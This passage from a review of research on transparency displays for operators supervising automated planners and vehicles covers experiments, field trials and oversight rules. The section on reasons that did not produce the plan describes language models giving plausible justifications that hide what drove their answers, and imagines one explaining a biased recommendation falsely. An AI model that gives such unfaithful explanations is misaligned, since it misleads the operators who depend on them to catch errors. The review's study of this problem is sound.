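Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much when it failed, which is when an operator most needs the display. It also increased dependence on the automation most when the automation failed. It seems odd that people could depend more on failing automation and still make fewer errors. One possible reason is that the two figures come from different experiments, since few studies measure every outcome.

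A competing analysis is much less encouraging. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) identified 46 eligible experiments and found "little evidence" that transparency is a generalizable principle. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that the ten comparable studies pooled in one of the analyses do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

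The two analyses differ in what they count as comparable. Sargent and colleagues covered 81 studies but, according to Rajabiyazdi, did not specify a basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi pooled experiments only if they made the same kind of comparison, such as a display with and without one extra type of information. This stricter method gives a more meaningful average but leaves few studies to calculate it from, and a real benefit can easily go undetected in ten studies. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Leaving those results out would normally make transparency look better than it is, so correcting for them would be unlikely to strengthen the case for it.

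For a designer, the spread of results matters as much as the average. If the average benefit were 0.5 and the true benefit varied between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one system in six would do worse with the transparent display. Rajabiyazdi therefore recommends calculating a prediction interval, the range within which the effect in a new system would probably fall. A favourable average is a reason to try a display, but if the interval is wide, the designer has reason to test the display before relying on it.

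*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 experiments without pooling their results. It concludes that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. Only two of the studies recorded a higher workload. Outside the review, however, Bond found that participants in a fishing task became overwhelmed as transparency increased, with no change in their performance or awareness. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) also describes findings on whether explanations from machine-learning aids affect decisions as inconsistent.

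Few of the 17 experiments used professionals. Twelve used students or other people without relevant expertise. By the review's count, four used experts, but two of those recruited car drivers. Of the other two, one used airline pilots and one used nuclear plant operators.

### A confidence rating at sea

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) expected transparency to help, partly because of a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that Wickens co-wrote, but their own results were disappointing. They describe the effect on accuracy in that meta-analysis as large in one place and small to medium in another, so the exact figures need some caution.

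In their second experiment, 56 psychology students each steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another vessel. Software recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to act. Half the students also saw the software's confidence in its advice. The software was right on 24 of the 32 occasions when it recommended a turn:

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Advice students followed (both groups) |
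|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The rating made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the software. Students who saw the rating followed 61% of the bad advice, compared with 51% for those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

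Pharmer and colleagues reasonably conclude that transparency is not a solution for every task, but they tested a weak form of it. The software's accuracy varied from 58% to 100%, while the rating shown to students varied only from 65% to 80%, which obscured most of the difference between safe and doubtful advice. Even the most doubtful advice was right more often than wrong, so the rating never gave students a reason to reject it outright. The students may also have judged the difficulty from the ships' positions.

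An explanation before the task looked more useful. In the first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the software took account of the collision regulations, which normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The students followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment with software that ignored the regulations. They also followed less of its bad advice (68% instead of 85%). But the researchers changed the software as well as the instructions, and the two experiments had different participants, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

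### Professional operators

The best test with professionals was a set of three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant and reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, licensed operators ran the plant with different kinds of automation and different amounts of information about that automation.

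The first two experiments concerned automation that controlled individual components. The transparent displays showed the automation's current activity beside the relevant component, and some operators also heard spoken messages. Operators with the extra information responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness higher when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

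In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold. Extra displays showed its current step, its alerts and its past and planned actions. The displays did not clearly improve awareness, workload or task success, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's condition less often.

Component automation resembles a boat's autopilot, and the plant-wide agent resembles a planner that directs a whole team. The results could therefore mean that transparency helps less with planners, but the location of the information also differed. It appeared beside the equipment in the first two experiments and on separate displays in the third, and operators who are reading about the agent on a separate display are not watching the plant. If location was the cause, a designer could avoid the harm by putting the planner's reasons on the map, next to the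 vehicles they concern.

A second test used Army pilots, although they were not supervising several vehicles. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four cockpit-like tasks at once. Software could take over some of the tasks when it estimated that the pilot was overloaded. In half the sessions, a panel showed this estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change.

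The study by Vogl and colleagues is poor evidence for hiding information from professionals. They conclude that the panel raised workload, and they recommend hiding such information by default in demanding flight, but their figures do not clearly support this. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. The table of averages, read as labelled, shows better multitasking with the panel, while the text describes the opposite. Pilots also scored higher with the panel on questions about what would happen next, though lower on questions about what was happening now.

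Pilots scored about 0.84 out of 1 on understanding the current situation when the software needed their approval to take over a task, and 0.64 when it didn't. Having to approve a change may make operators notice it, whatever else is on the screen.

### Reasons that did not produce the plan

In the vehicle-selection task, the researchers plant the planner's mistake and design the display to reveal it, so a missing rain symbol shows that the planner did not account for rain. This explanation is faithful, meaning it reports the factors that produced the recommendation. The experiments measure whether people use faithful explanations, but a planner used in real operations may not provide them.

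The risk is greatest with software that learns from examples, or with a language model that writes its own reasons. Suppose a planner has learned from past rescues in which the coastguard nearly always sent the aircraft, and now recommends the aircraft almost regardless of conditions. A language model asked to explain the choice could write that the aircraft is fastest and that the planner has allowed for rain on its route, because a sensible person would justify it that way. The operator compares the explanation with the map, finds the rain on both, and accepts the recommendation, even though the same check would have caught the error in the laboratory.

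Language models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The models were answering questions rather than directing vehicles, and they were much weaker than today's. But the experiment shows why a fluent reason is not evidence of how a model reached its answer.

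Designers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the planner lists speed as its reason for choosing the aircraft, they can run it again with the aircraft ten minutes slower than the boat. If it still recommends the aircraft, speed was probably not the reason. A changed recommendation is weaker evidence that the stated reason is true, because the test covers only one change in one situation, and a planner may weigh speed properly on a calm day but not in a squall. Designers also have to run the tests before the mission unless the planner is fast enough to run many times during it.

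An explanation that does not reflect how the planner chose its plan can still contain useful facts. If a separate program calculates the arrival times, the operator can use them to compare the vehicles even if the planner did not. These times help the operator judge the plan, but they do not show which factors the planner left out.

A simple, readable model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Rajabiyazdi had 24 chemical engineering students judge the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning aid. She kept the model small enough for people to follow, and showed them how much each measurement counted, the rules behind the answer, or both. She found no evidence that these explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, although with 24 students she could have missed a modest benefit.

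### One commander and a hundred robots

Researchers have used field trials to answer a different question, whether one person can direct many real vehicles at all. OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, ended in 2021 with an exercise at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, describes how a single commander there directed a mixed swarm of small aircraft and ground robots. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional model of the site, and gave them ready-made tactics, much like the plays at the IMPACT station. Estimates from body-worn sensors put the commander's workload above the overload threshold at times, but only briefly.

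This is encouraging for displays that show the group's intent, because nobody could have read a separate explanation for each of 100 robots. But the trial did not compare different displays, so the commander may have coped because of the display, long practice, or how little help the robots needed. The trial also did not measure how many bad plans a commander in that position would catch, since a field exercise has no planted errors to count.

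### What the rules require

Rules on human oversight require more than displays have been shown to deliver in the experiments. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, to give them feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not include predictions or a confidence estimate for each recommendation, so an interface limited to SAT level 1 might satisfy them. The directive also calls for training and realistic testing, but it would not cover an unarmed search aircraft.

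The European Union's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, and must come with instructions that describe their purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the design must enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

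Many unmanned vehicles fall outside these articles. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves unmanned aircraft and marine equipment largely to the laws for those products. The planner on the coast might be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services. But the duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

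Rules for particular vehicles tend to cover the interface only in general terms. European authorities accept a risk assessment method called SORA for riskier drone flights, and one of its objectives is that the controls and information should not confuse or unreasonably tire the crew. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a non-mandatory code for ships in May 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe a draft that covers system design, connectivity and risk assessment, with human factors as a core concern.

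A display can meet some of these duties by itself, such as reporting a vehicle's status, stating the conditions its designers tested it in and providing a button that stops it. It is harder to design a display that makes operators aware of automation bias, and they can still accept a wrong plan when they have the evidence, the authority and the button to stop it. Reminders to check did not make the Australian students more accurate, and in many cases a fuller display barely changed how often they rejected bad advice.

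The rules partly reflect this. The AI Act also requires organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the US directive calls for operators to be trained. The first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues gives some support for explaining the software beforehand, and the pilots' results suggest it matters whether the software asks before it acts.

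An organization can measure whether its operators catch errors. If they reject 29 out of 29 planted errors, the tester can be about 95% confident that they would reject at least 90% of errors of that kind. The tester has to plant the errors because a planner that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions would take about 29,000 decisions to make 29 of them. But operators who see an error every few minutes will check more carefully than operators who see one a year, so the test will make the display look better than it is. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by occasionally inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see during ordinary shifts. A control room could do the same with bad recommendations, as long as the software withdraws each one before a vehicle acts on it.
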